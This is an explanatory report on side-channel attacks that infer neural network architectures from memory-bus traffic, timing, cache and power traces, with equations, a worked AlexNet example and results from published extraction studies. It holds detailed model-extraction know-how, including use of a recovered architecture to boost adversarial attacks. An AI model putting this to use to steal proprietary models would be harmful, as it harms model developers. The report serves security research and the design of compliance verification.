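# Side-channel attacks that recover neural network architecture from memory traffic and timing

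## What a network's architecture is and why running it leaves traces

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of fairly simple calculations on numbers. Each step in the series is a layer. A network's architecture is the number, types and dimensions of its layers and how they connect. Many companies keep their networks' architectures secret. But a computer that runs a network has to fetch and store data for one layer after another, and the time this takes, the data it sends over wires and the power it draws all depend on the layers. Since 2018 researchers have used these by-products to work out the structure of networks without opening their files.

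### Layers, dimensions and weights

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, distinguish a network's architecture from its parameters. The parameters are mostly weights, numbers learned in training that the computer reads from memory whenever the network runs. Two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different weights because their developers trained them on different data.

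The simplest type of layer is fully connected. It has a separate weight for every pairing of an input number with an output number, so a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 14,336 needs close to 59 million weights. A convolutional layer, the main type used in image recognition, needs far fewer because it slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its dimensions include the size and number of the filters and how far they move at each step. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the first convolutional layer has about 35,000 weights and puts out about 290,000 numbers, while the first fully connected layer has almost 38 million weights and puts out only 4,096 numbers. Smaller layers between these perform operations such as shrinking the image or replacing negative numbers with zero.

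Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They depend on attention layers, which let the calculation for each token use information from the tokens before it. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value goes into the result. Several "heads" do this in parallel. The transformer, the standard design for language models, follows each attention step with a feed-forward block of fully connected layers, and people usually count the two together as one layer.

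Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the architecture of an 8-billion-weight model: 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (how many numbers represent a token between layers), a feed-forward dimension of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Those figures determine the number of weights. The formulas in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, give 176 million weights for each layer's feed-forward block and about 42 million for its attention part. The 32 layers together hold roughly 7 billion weights, and most of the remaining billion is in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

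The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, a handful of numbers compared with 8 billion. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, contrast the billions of parameters in a network with the short, fixed-length keys that earlier attacks on cryptographic hardware targeted. An architecture is much closer in size to one of those keys, which helps explain why measurements far too crude to recover weights can still narrow down the structure.

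Newer architectures take more detail to describe. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 93 layers. All but one are "mixture-of-experts" layers, which have many feed-forward blocks (the experts) instead of one and send each token through only a few. The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 896 experts per layer, of which each token uses 16, so processing a token involves about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. The attention layers come in two kinds, 69 of one and 24 of the other. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot replaced those 24 with a third kind in the successor model, K3.1 Pro, in November. An observer who recovered only the depth and width would miss that change.

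### One layer on an accelerator

Large networks run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's TPUs are another. An accelerator has only small memories on the processor die. Its large memory is off-chip, and in AI hardware this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of separate memory chips in the same package as the processor.

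*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a TPU performs a matrix multiplication, the core of most layers. The chip copies pieces of the input and weights from HBM, its off-chip memory, into a small memory next to its arithmetic units, multiplies them, and copies the result back to HBM piece by piece. The next layer then reads this result as its input. These reads and writes to HBM are the memory traffic, and each has an address, a size and a time.

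Processors also have a cache, a small, fast memory on the die that keeps recently used data so the chip doesn't have to fetch it again. The cache hardly helps with the weights of a large language model. At two bytes per weight, one layer of the Llama model above takes up 436 megabytes. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs have 50 megabytes of shared cache and the newer Blackwell GPUs about 126, according to freeCodeCamp's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture*, so nearly all the weights have to come from HBM on every pass. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can read at most 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Modular's *GPU memory*. Reading one layer therefore takes at least 0.13 milliseconds, and reading all 32 takes a little over 4. But a small network that fits in the cache may cause very little memory traffic after its first run.

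A language model writes its answer one token at a time and goes through all its layers again for each one. Lockwood explains in notes on language-model inference that most of this phase consists of loading the weights, and the keys and values of all earlier tokens, from HBM. Engineers call the stored keys and values the "KV cache", although they sit in off-chip memory and are not a cache in the sense above. In the Llama example, the model loads the same number of bytes of weights for every token, while the keys and values grow by about 4 kilobytes per layer with each token of the conversation. Part of the traffic therefore depends on the model alone and part on what the user has typed.

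Layer boundaries are also less clear on real chips. A GPU runs a network as a sequence of kernels, small programs that the main processor launches one after another. Kernels correspond only loosely to layers and aren't labeled by layer. Hu and colleagues report that a single convolutional layer can become more than ten kernels and a typical network of the time anywhere from 65 to 1,500, and that Nvidia's software library chooses at run time among seven ways to carry out a convolution. TPUs can load the feed-forward weights while the attention step is still computing, so the reads for one step overlap with the arithmetic of another.

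### Side channels and traces

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), a paper on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), lists power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, timing, light and sound as examples. The idea long predates its use on neural networks. In 1999, Kocher and colleagues introduced attacks that used the power consumption of microcontrollers running cryptographic algorithms, where small variations can reveal a secret key. A trace is a time-ordered recording of a side channel during one or more runs.

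Memory traffic is the trace most directly linked to a network's architecture. The amount of traffic from each layer depends on the sizes of its input, weights and output, and the order of the accesses follows the order of the layers. If a layer reads from an address that a much earlier layer wrote to, the two are probably connected.

A kernel's running time depends on both memory traffic and arithmetic. The kernel cannot finish until its data have arrived and the chip has done the multiplications, so bigger layers generally take longer. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) attributes a significant part of the running time to moving data from the GPU's memories to its cores. Timing is therefore less specific than a traffic trace, because a single duration combines several quantities that the trace would record separately.

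The cache leaks information because programs share it, and a running network pushes out other programs' data when it loads its own. A second program can detect this by timing its own reads, since data take longer to arrive from off-chip memory than from the cache. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) relies on the fact that a network's architecture determines the number of matrix multiplications and the size of the matrices, both of which affect the pattern of cache use.

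A chip's transistors draw power when they switch, and the changing currents emit electromagnetic radiation. In a power trace, a burst of multiplications looks different from a wait for data. Mohammadi and colleagues note that simple inspection of such traces can expose the boundaries between layers, but they warn that varying input sizes, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling all add noise.

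Encrypting the memory protects the weights but doesn't stop this leakage, because the processor still has to request particular addresses at particular times. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) calls the access pattern of an encrypted model "enough to reveal the model architecture", which is a bit too strong as a general rule. Often the observer is left with a candidate set, meaning all the architectures that fit the measurements, which may contain one architecture or many.

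### Why developers keep architectures secret

Many developers publish their models' architectures. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka has collected diagrams and fact sheets for 93 language models, most of them with the public configuration file that sets out the dimensions, so nobody needs a side channel to learn their structure. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most commercial providers of language models do not publish their architectures. Their customers reach the model through an API, an interface for other programs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such interfaces as allowing only inputs and outputs, while the architecture and parameters stay hidden.

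The main motive is commercial. Depth, width and the number of weights together determine what a model costs to run, so a rival who knew them could estimate a competitor's expenses. A new design can also be valuable in itself. Moonshot credits the architecture of Kimi K3 with an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, though this is the company's own figure and it then released the design publicly. The Llama 3 paper, by contrast, describes a standard transformer and attributes the models' gains mainly to better data and larger scale. How much a company loses when its architecture leaks must depend heavily on how unusual the architecture is. Even K3, by Raschka's account, is largely a scaled-up version of a model that Moonshot had already published, and its one new component also appears in another open model.

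Knowing a network's architecture can also help an attacker fool it. To attack an image classifier, someone can train a substitute network, find small alterations to images that fool the substitute, and try them on the original. This works better when the two networks resemble each other. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, attempts to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time without knowledge of the architecture and 75.9% of the time with the architecture they had recovered. These results concern image classifiers from 2019, and new tests would be needed to show a similar effect for today's language models.

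### Who might be observing

The usefulness of a side channel depends on who has access to it. An attacker who can attach a probe to the hardware gets the best view of memory traffic. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who owns a device containing the network, such as a self-driving car's computer, and taps the connections between the GPU, its memory and the main processor. This attacker sees the address and time of every memory access and whether it was a read or a write, but never the data. Opening one device is enough to expose the model in every other device that carries it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much harder to probe because its connections run inside the chip package.

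An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the victim's network doesn't need physical access to the machine. The attacker might rent space on a cloud server that also runs the network. The program cannot read the victim's memory, so it relies on the cache they share or on the delays that arise when a GPU switches between users.

An observer with an antenna must be near the chip but doesn't need to open it or run anything on it. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) assumes such a passive, non-invasive attacker, who measures timing and electromagnetic emissions.

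A remote customer has the least information, seeing the answers an API returns and how long they took to arrive. Providers can reduce the extra numbers they send with each answer, but Ellis and colleagues argue that providers cannot easily hide the response time.

Unlike the others, the last kind of observer gets an official log from the owner of the chips, and so doesn't have to tap a bus or filter out interference from other programs. But the two sides can agree in advance how finely the log divides the activity, whether by single memory access, by kernel, by second or by whole job. Suppose that an agreement on AI obliges one party (the prover) to log the memory traffic of its accelerators so that another party (the verifier) can check compliance. How much of a secret architecture could the verifier reconstruct from that log, and how coarse would the log have to be to prevent this?

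## What memory traffic and timing determine in theory

Suppose an observer records the address and time of every memory access a network makes, and whether it was a read or a write. The record gives the size of each block of data but not its shape. A block of 43,264 numbers could be 256 grids of 13×13 or 64 grids of 26×26, and the traffic would look the same. To infer the architecture from these sizes, the observer has to use the arithmetic relationships between the sizes in each layer.

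### The equations for a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of square grids. If there are D_in grids and each is W_in values wide, the input has W_in² × D_in values. (A colour photograph has three grids, for red, green and blue.) Each filter is F values wide and F high and reaches through the whole stack, so it has F² × D_in weights. One filter makes one output grid, which means that a layer with D_out output grids has D_out filters. This gives three equations:

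- input size = W_in² × D_in
- output size = W_out² × D_out
- number of weights = F² × D_in × D_out

The widths also depend on each other. The filter moves S positions at a time (the stride), and designers often add P rows of zeros around the edges of the input (the padding). Counting the positions where the filter can stop gives the width of the grid that the convolution makes:

- W_conv = (W_in + 2P − F) / S + 1, rounded down

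Many layers then apply pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping, for example, only the largest value in each 3×3 patch. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava point out in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that the processor writes the grid to memory only after pooling, so the observer sees W_out but not W_conv.

Running time helps narrow down a layer's possible dimensions. Before pooling, the layer computes W_conv² × D_out values, each of which takes F² × D_in multiplications, so the number of multiplications is W_conv² times the number of weights. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, the layer's running time should be roughly proportional to the number of multiplications. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) found that total time rose with filter size and fell with longer strides. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that first solves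 the size equations, then discards the solutions whose multiplication counts don't match the measured times.

Fully connected layers are much easier to recover. The number of weights is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, so any two of these numbers determine the third. AlexNet's first fully connected layer has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it has 37,748,736 weights.

For convolutional layers there are still more unknowns than equations, so Liu and colleagues narrow the search with limits from an earlier attack. The stride can't exceed the filter width, the padding must be narrower than the filter, and the filter can be at most half as wide as the input. These limits mostly reflect designers' habits. For example, a 3×3 filter can run over a 5×5 input, but the half-width limit would exclude it.

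### Layer boundaries and branches

Before using the equations, the observer has to divide the record into layers. In the simplest accelerators, each layer's whole output passes through off-chip memory because the data between layers is too large to fit on the chip (Alwani, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Fused-Layer CNN Accelerators*). Liu and colleagues therefore mark the start of a new layer at the first read from an address that the processor has already written to during the run. What the processor wrote before that read is the previous layer's output, and addresses that it only reads hold weights or the original input.

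The record of reads and writes also shows connections that skip layers. In a plain chain, each layer's input is only what the previous layer wrote. Some networks also have a bypass, which carries one layer's output past the next few layers and combines it with theirs. The record then contains a step that reads two blocks, one written by the previous layer and one written several layers earlier. The step probably adds the blocks if they and the result are all the same size, and probably joins them end to end if the result is as large as the two together.

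A cache can hide some of these reads, but bypasses tend to stay visible. According to Hu and colleagues, a GPU finishes one branch before it starts another, so the cache has often dropped the older data by the time the GPU needs it. In their measurements, more than 98% of the reads in addition layers missed the cache and went to off-chip memory. An attacker may also infer false layer boundaries, because GPU software sometimes writes scratch data and reads it back within a single layer.

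This method requires memory addresses, but an attacker without them may still be able to recover the architecture from the rate of traffic. The attack in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) finds layer boundaries from changes in the accelerator's use of memory bandwidth, then passes each layer's segment of the bandwidth trace to a classifier that estimates the layer's dimensions.

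### AlexNet's second layer

Suppose the observer has solved AlexNet's first layer and so knows that the second convolutional layer takes in 96 grids of 27×27. From the traffic, the observer counts 614,400 weights and 43,264 output values. Dividing the number of weights by 96 gives F² × D_out = 6,400.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) lists nine solutions, from 1,600 filters of 2×2 to a single filter of 80×80. It omits a tenth that also fits, 6,400 filters of 1×1. The output size rules out five of the ten, because 43,264 divided by D_out must be a perfect square, and it is only for filters 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 wide. Since the input is 27 wide, the half-width limit then rules out widths of 20, 40 and 80.

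So the filter is either 5×5 or 10×10. Three ways to complete the layer are:

| Filter | Stride | Padding | Pooling | Output | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 1 | 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 13×13×256 | 614,400 | 448 million |
| 5×5 | 2 | 1 | none | 13×13×256 | 614,400 | 104 million |
| 10×10 | 1 | 4 | none | 26×26×64 | 614,400 | 415 million |

The top row is the real AlexNet. All three versions produce the same amount of traffic, so only timing can distinguish them. Even a rough timing rules out the middle row, which has less than a quarter as many multiplications as the real one. The 10×10 version in the bottom row has only 7% fewer, so ruling it out takes a more precise measurement.

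Whether a 7% difference in multiplications shows up in the running time depends on the chip. Weerasena and Mishra simulated this layer on two kinds of accelerator. One keeps 40 multipliers busy and took 11,197,441 cycles, one more than the number of multiplications divided by 40. By the same calculation, the 10×10 version would take about 10.4 million cycles, so an attacker with a good timer could tell the two versions apart.

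The other accelerator works through each output grid in blocks of 10×4 values, so it needs 21 blocks to cover either a 27×27 or a 26×26 grid. It took 12,902,401 cycles for the real layer, and Weerasena and Mishra's formula for this design predicts the same time for the 10×10 version. Their attack tells the two apart by counting accesses inside the chip. The accelerator spends F² × D_in cycles on its first output value, which is 2,400 cycles with a 5×5 filter and would be 9,600 with a 10×10 one. An observer who sees only off-chip traffic can't count these accesses.

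AlexNet's third layer doesn't distinguish the two possible second layers either. It has 884,736 weights and writes 64,896 values. These numbers fit 384 filters of 3×3 after the real second layer, or 384 filters of 6×6 with a stride of 2 after the version with 10×10 filters. Both options need the same number of multiplications and produce 384 grids of 13×13, and the two networks are the same from there on.

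### From single layers to a candidate set

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so every solution for one layer leads to a separate set of equations for the next. This often eliminates wrong solutions, because the next layer's equations then have no whole-number solution. The remaining options multiply across layers, so two independent choices in each of ten layers would give 1,024 candidate architectures.

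*Cache Telepathy* reports more candidate architectures for the deeper of two networks. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, some parameters in one part of the network still had two or four possible values, and 6,144 candidates remained with one matrix multiplication library and 512 with another. The shallower VGG-16 had 64 and 16. But more layers don't always mean more candidates. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, networks of four, five, seven and eight layers had 4, 6, 1 and 8 candidates respectively. The count depends on whether the numbers in a particular network factor in more than one way.

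Knowing how people usually design networks shrinks the set of candidate architectures further. If a designer repeats the same block throughout the network, the observer has to work out that block only once. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) reports that layer sizes in the contemporary networks it examined mostly have the form M² × N, where M is large and N is comparatively small in the first few layers. It shows that an observer can use such regularities to discard many candidates. An observer who relies on them may also discard the correct architecture if it is unusual.

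Liu and colleagues describe a last step in which the attacker trains every remaining candidate and keeps the most accurate. This produces a good classifier, which may be all the attacker wants, but they concede that it may not be the original network.

Someone checking whether a model complies with a rule may not need to identify its exact architecture. sept-usc's *Wave*, the code for a 2026 paper on overseeing AI models, tests whether a model is at least as large as an agreed minimum. A solver searches for any architecture below that minimum that would fit the readings from the GPU's counters. If it finds none, the model passes, even if many larger architectures would fit.

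### A transformer writing one token at a time

Transformers have far fewer dimensions to find. *ProfInfer* (2026) describes Llama-family models as stacks of identically shaped layers. The models differ mainly in the number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads. A simplified transformer has only two unknowns, the number of layers L and the width d. In each layer, the attention step has four d × d weight matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward block has two matrices, from width d to 4d and back, which add 8d² weights for a total of 12d² per layer.

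At a width of 4,096, each layer has 201 million weights, or 403 megabytes at 2 bytes per weight. A model with 32 such layers has 12.9 gigabytes of weights, not counting the token tables. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight but does only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. The arithmetic takes much less time than the reading, so the running time is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. At 2 terabytes per second, a layer takes about 0.2 milliseconds and a token takes about 6.4 milliseconds. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) does the same calculation for a model with 7 billion weights on Nvidia's A100 GPU and gets about 7 milliseconds.

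The total says little about the model's shape:

| Layers | Width | Per layer | Time per layer | Per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 1,611 MB | 0.81 ms | 12.9 GB | 6.4 ms |
| 32 | 4,096 | 403 MB | 0.20 ms | 12.9 GB | 6.4 ms |
| 128 | 2,048 | 101 MB | 0.05 ms | 12.9 GB | 6.4 ms |

Ellis and colleagues describe a language model by its depth, width and total number of weights, but the traffic per token gives only the total. The total depends on the number of layers L and the width d only through L × d², so a model with half the width and four times as many layers has the same number of weights. If the observer knows the total to within 1% and assumes that the model has between 16 and 128 layers and a width divisible by 128, 25 combinations remain, including 24 layers of width 4,736 and 57 layers of width 3,072.

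Layer boundaries remove the ambiguity because the observer can count the segments to get the depth, then divide the bytes in one segment by 24 and take the square root to get the width. The square root halves small relative errors. If the byte count is off by 1%, the width is off by about 20 in 4,096, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 128 still gives the right width.

But finding the boundaries between layers takes a different method. With one user, a layer passes only 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes, to the next. These can stay in the cache, so the read that marked a new layer in AlexNet may never reach off-chip memory. Hu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with image classifiers, where their size estimates were less accurate for the small fully connected layers at the end. Transformers have another marker, because each layer reads back the keys and values of earlier tokens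 for every new token. By then the chip has read gigabytes of weights, which have probably pushed the keys and values out of the cache, so these reads should appear in the record once per layer.

The 12d² formula also doesn't fit every model. The 8-billion-weight Llama model has three feed-forward matrices per layer and shares keys and values among its heads, so the formula would give a width of 4,263 instead of 4,096 for its 436-megabyte layers. A record that separates the matrix multiplications avoids this error. *Sangam* (2025) counts seven of them in a transformer layer, plus one at the end of the model. In Llama, the matrix that produces the attention step's output has d² weights, so its size gives the width. The size of the next matrix then gives the feed-forward dimension.

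Timing alone is a less reliable guide to a model's size than the number of bytes it reads. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured language models running for a single user and found that Nvidia's L4 GPU reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The H100 spent much of its time waiting for the main processor to launch the next kernel. An attacker who timed the H100 and assumed full bandwidth would overestimate the size of the weights almost fourfold. These delays could, however, help distinguish a deep model from a wide one. A model with 128 layers launches about four times as many kernels as one with 32, so it should run more slowly even if both read 12.9 gigabytes per token.

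### How optimisations change the equations

Real systems rarely run a model for one user on one chip at 2 bytes per weight. Most of the differences fit into a slightly longer equation for the simplified transformer:

- bytes per layer on each chip = (12d² × b + 4d × T) / n

Here b is the number of bytes per weight, n is the number of chips that share each layer, and T is the total number of tokens in the conversations the system is currently handling. Each of those tokens has a key and a value of d numbers, at 2 bytes per number. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) divides the traffic similarly, with a small separate term for writing new keys and values.

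Modeling time takes a second equation, because either memory or arithmetic can be the bottleneck. *LazyWeights* (2026) models time as the larger of the time to read the bytes and the time to do the arithmetic. If the chips process M tokens together, the arithmetic comes to about 24d² × M operations per layer.

Batching, or handling several users' requests together, affects T and M. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the 12d² term doesn't change. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) gives the traffic of a single matrix multiplication as (M + N) × K × b bytes in and M × N × b bytes out, where M here is the number of input rows, K × N is the size of the weight matrix, and b is the number of bytes per value. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, going from one user to 64 adds about half a megabyte of input to 33.6 megabytes of weights.

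Unlike the weights, the keys and values are separate for each user. In the example, they produce as much traffic as the weights once T reaches 6d, or 24,576 tokens, which is equivalent to 32 users with 768 tokens each. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts the weights' share of memory bandwidth at 90 to 99% in typical workloads. In this example the share falls below 90% at about 2,700 tokens, although a model that shares keys and values among its heads, as Llama does, could handle roughly four times as many before that happened. An observer who can see addresses can separate the two kinds of traffic because the chip reads the same weights at every step. An observer who can't see them can still measure how traffic grows with conversation length and extrapolate back to zero length.

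Large batches also change what the running time measures. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations and read about 2 terabytes per second, so the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at around 150 tokens per step. Beyond that, time is proportional to d² × M, so a narrow model with a large batch can take as long as a wide model with a smaller one. The same happens when a model first processes a user's prompt, because it processes many tokens together.

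In an image classifier, batching multiplies the input and output sizes but doesn't change the weights. Hu and colleagues divide by the batch size before they solve for the dimensions, but an observer may not know the batch size. Four 27×27 images contain as many values as one 54×54 image, and both require four times as many multiplications as a single 27×27 image. An observer can work out the batch size from a fully connected layer, where inputs times outputs equals the number of weights for a single image. With four images, the product is 16 times the number of weights.

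On-chip memory can make the traffic smaller or larger than the equations predict. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* multiplies the weight traffic by a correction factor that depends on the model's size, because small models benefit more from the cache. Some accelerators keep all the weights on the chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their makers do this to avoid the limits of off-chip bandwidth, and it removes the 12d² term from the off-chip traffic. A chip with too little memory, however, has to fetch the same data several times. An observer who sees the addresses can count each one only once, but an observer who sees only the number of bytes would overestimate the layer's size. Shrivastava and Sarangi note that in a convolutional layer, the number of times the chip reads an input value also hints at the number of output grids.

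Kernel fusion combines several operations into one kernel and keeps the data between them on the chip. Fusing whole layers removes the boundary between them from the traffic. If a chip fused AlexNet's second and third layers, the observer would see one step with 1,499,136 weights that turns 96 grids of 27×27 into 64,896 values. No single convolutional layer fits those numbers, which would suggest that the step contains more than one layer, but the observer would then have to search through pairs of layers, and there are many more pairs than single layers. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that fusing and splitting layers made the search only moderately harder, since the amounts and repetitions of traffic remain informative. In a language model, fusion has less effect on total traffic because the chip still has to read every weight.

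Quantisation reduces b by storing each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which creates a new ambiguity. A layer of width 8,192 with 4-bit weights takes up 403 megabytes, the same as a layer of width 4,096 with 16-bit weights, apart from a few scaling factors that quantised models also store. With 8-bit weights the width would be 5,793, which looks unlikely because it isn't a multiple of 128. Traffic from keys and values can help distinguish between these widths. If the model stores them at 2 bytes per number and doesn't share them between heads, the traffic per layer grows with each token by 16 kilobytes at a width of 4,096 and by 32 kilobytes at 8,192. However, a model can also quantise keys and values or share them between heads.

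Compression makes b harder to guess. *LazyWeights* gives common weight values shorter codes than rare ones, so the number of bytes depends on the weights' values as well as how many weights there are. Its tests also show that hardware matters to a timing attack. Running time depended mainly on the number of bytes on Nvidia's Orin Nano Super board, but on the amount of arithmetic on the older Nano, where smaller weights saved little time.

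Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators divide them in one of two common ways. The first gives each chip a share of every layer, and n in the equation is the number of chips sharing it. With four chips, each reads 101 megabytes per layer, and its traffic looks like that of a model with 32 layers of width 2,048. The second gives each chip some complete layers. Each chip's traffic then shows the right width, but with eight chips the model would seem to have only four layers. An observer needs records from all the chips, or at least needs to know how many there are and how the operator divided the model among them.

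## Experiments that watch the memory bus

The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its off-chip memory. To use the size equations, an attacker must record the traffic on those wires and then work around whatever the recording leaves out. Most of the research since 2018 has been about working around these gaps. In several studies, the researchers produced traces with a simulator or a profiler, which is software that measures a program as it runs, instead of recording a bus. Such studies can show how much of the architecture a trace reveals, but not how hard the trace would be to get.

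### Complete traces from an accelerator

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) described the attack that later studies mostly build on or challenge. Their observer can feed images to an accelerator and see the address and time of every access to off-chip memory, and whether it was a read or a write. The accelerator encrypts the data, so the observer can't read the weights. According to *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, the hardware was an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to test their own designs.

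Hua and colleagues narrowed AlexNet down to 24 architectures. These differ in three places:

| Layer | Options | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3×3 or 4×4 pooling, with different padding |
| Second and third | 2 | 256 filters of 5×5, then 384 of 3×3; or 64 filters of 10×10, then 384 of 6×6 |
| Fourth | 1 | no choice left |
| Fifth | 6 | between 64 and 1,024 filters, with various kinds of pooling |

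The options for the second and third layers are the same two that the traffic equations left open in the previous section, so the timing in this experiment evidently didn't distinguish between them either. Three of the six options for the fifth layer look like a mistake, because each has 1,024 filters of 3×3 and would need 3,538,944 weights, four times as many as the real layer. An observer with an exact count of the weights could rule these out, leaving 12 candidates.

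To choose among the 24 candidates, Hua and colleagues trained them all and measured how often each one's first guess was right on images it had not seen. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The real AlexNet came fourth, at 57.3%, so an attacker who chose the most accurate network would have the wrong architecture, though a slightly better classifier than the original. The top three beat AlexNet by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, and another round of training might well have changed the order.

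SqueezeNet, a later classifier with far fewer weights, has two ordinary convolutional layers and eight "fire modules", each made of three small convolutional layers, two of which work on the same input. Three bypasses connect modules that aren't next to each other. The branches and bypasses were visible in the record of reads and writes, but the dimensions were harder to determine. Hua and colleagues found nine options for the first layer, 12 for the fire modules and two for the last layer, and 329 valid combinations for the whole network.

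They then assumed that all eight fire modules have the same structure. This left only one option for the modules and the last layer, which reduced the total to nine. The assumption is true of SqueezeNet, but an attacker would have to guess that.

Training nine networks in full takes a lot of computing, so Hua and colleagues tried stopping early. After three passes through the training images, compared with about 70 by SqueezeNet's designers, the nine candidates already differed enough in accuracy to drop the worst. Such an early ranking can at best rule out weak candidates, since even full training put the real AlexNet in fourth place.

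Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on the four small networks described earlier. Their traces came from a simulator that gives every number its own address and stores the layers' data consecutively. This makes counting easy, but a GPU organizes memory very differently.

### GPUs, where the trace has gaps

In *DeepSniffer*, the 2020 version of their study of GPUs, Hu, Liang and colleagues object that Hua's method assumes all the weights and layer data appear on the bus. On a GPU, caching and scratch data distort the counts, and the hardware translates addresses by rules that Nvidia doesn't publish. With these errors in the sizes, solving the equations first and then deducing the layers from the solutions doesn't work well.

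Hu and colleagues reversed the order. They first identify the type of each layer, then find the connections, and then estimate the dimensions. For each kernel, the attacker knows how long it ran, how much it read and wrote, the ratio of its input to its output, and how many kernels earlier the GPU produced the data the kernel uses. A classifier that used these measurements one kernel at a time misclassified about 30% of kernels, and more than half in deeper networks.

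Hu and colleagues addressed this problem with a type of neural network common in speech recognition, which they used to find the most probable sequence of layers for the whole run. In speech, a single sound is often ambiguous, but the sounds around it limit which word it can be. Layers also tend to follow certain orders. A convolution tends to precede a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers, or a ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and designers have little reason to put two fully connected or convolutional layers directly in a row. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, used 80% of them for training, and tested the result on well-known image classifiers.

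They counted how many layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, as a share of the true length:

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 4.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 6.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% |
| NASNet-Large | 14.4% |

Even these low error rates produce many mistakes in a long sequence. ResNet-152 has about 500 steps, counting every normalisation and addition, so an error rate of 6.8% means roughly 35 mistakes. Most of them may not matter much. In the 2019 version, Hu and colleagues report that the occasional errors were missing or extra normalisation and ReLU steps, and that the attack correctly identified the convolutions, fully connected layers and junctions. NASNet, which a program designed, was the hardest of the six to recover and also has the most complicated connections.

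Memory addresses improved the labels only slightly. On random networks with several kinds of branches, the error was 12% without addresses and 10% with them, and for plain chains it was 6% either way. Addresses matter for the next step, which finds the connections by matching reads with earlier writes, though a few shared addresses are enough. An attacker who knows only the amounts of traffic has to assume that every layer feeds the next one, so the method then works only on simple chains.

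The attack is weakest at recovering layer dimensions. Hu and colleagues start from the ReLU steps, which fetch nearly all their input from off-chip memory, so the number of bytes read is close to the input's true size. For ResNet-18, they estimated that the first layer outputs 803,008 values. It actually outputs 64 grids of 112×112, or 802,816 values. Near the end of the network, they estimated 25,280 values instead of 25,088. Both errors are below 1%, but the equations in the previous section work only with exact numbers, and 803,008 values don't divide into 64 square grids of any whole-number width. An attacker therefore has to accept approximate matches, which leaves more candidates.

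Hu and colleagues assumed a stride of 1, as in many networks, and picked four sets of dimensions at random from those that fitted, rather than trying to find the exact ones. None of the four matched the real ResNet-18, yet the substitutes built from them raised attack success to the 75.9% described earlier. Substitutes from the ResNet family with other depths reached 43%, so a good part of the gain came from knowing what kind of network it was. The right sequence of layers is apparently enough to fool a classifier, even with the wrong sizes. A rival who wanted to copy the design or estimate its running costs would need the sizes too.

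Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an Nvidia K40, a GPU from 2013, and took all their measurements with Nvidia's own profiler instead of a probe on the memory bus. The profiler sorts its measurements by kernel. Someone recording a real bus would have to do this sorting by matching the time of each memory access against the messages that start and end each kernel, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. When Hu and colleagues randomly distorted the measurements by up to 30%, the average error in the layer sequence rose from 8% to 16%.

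The trained model can also identify only seven types of layer, all from image classifiers and none of them attention. Hu and colleagues say that an attacker could retrain it for other types, and that two other popular software frameworks schedule their kernels in a similar way. They didn't test either in a full attack.

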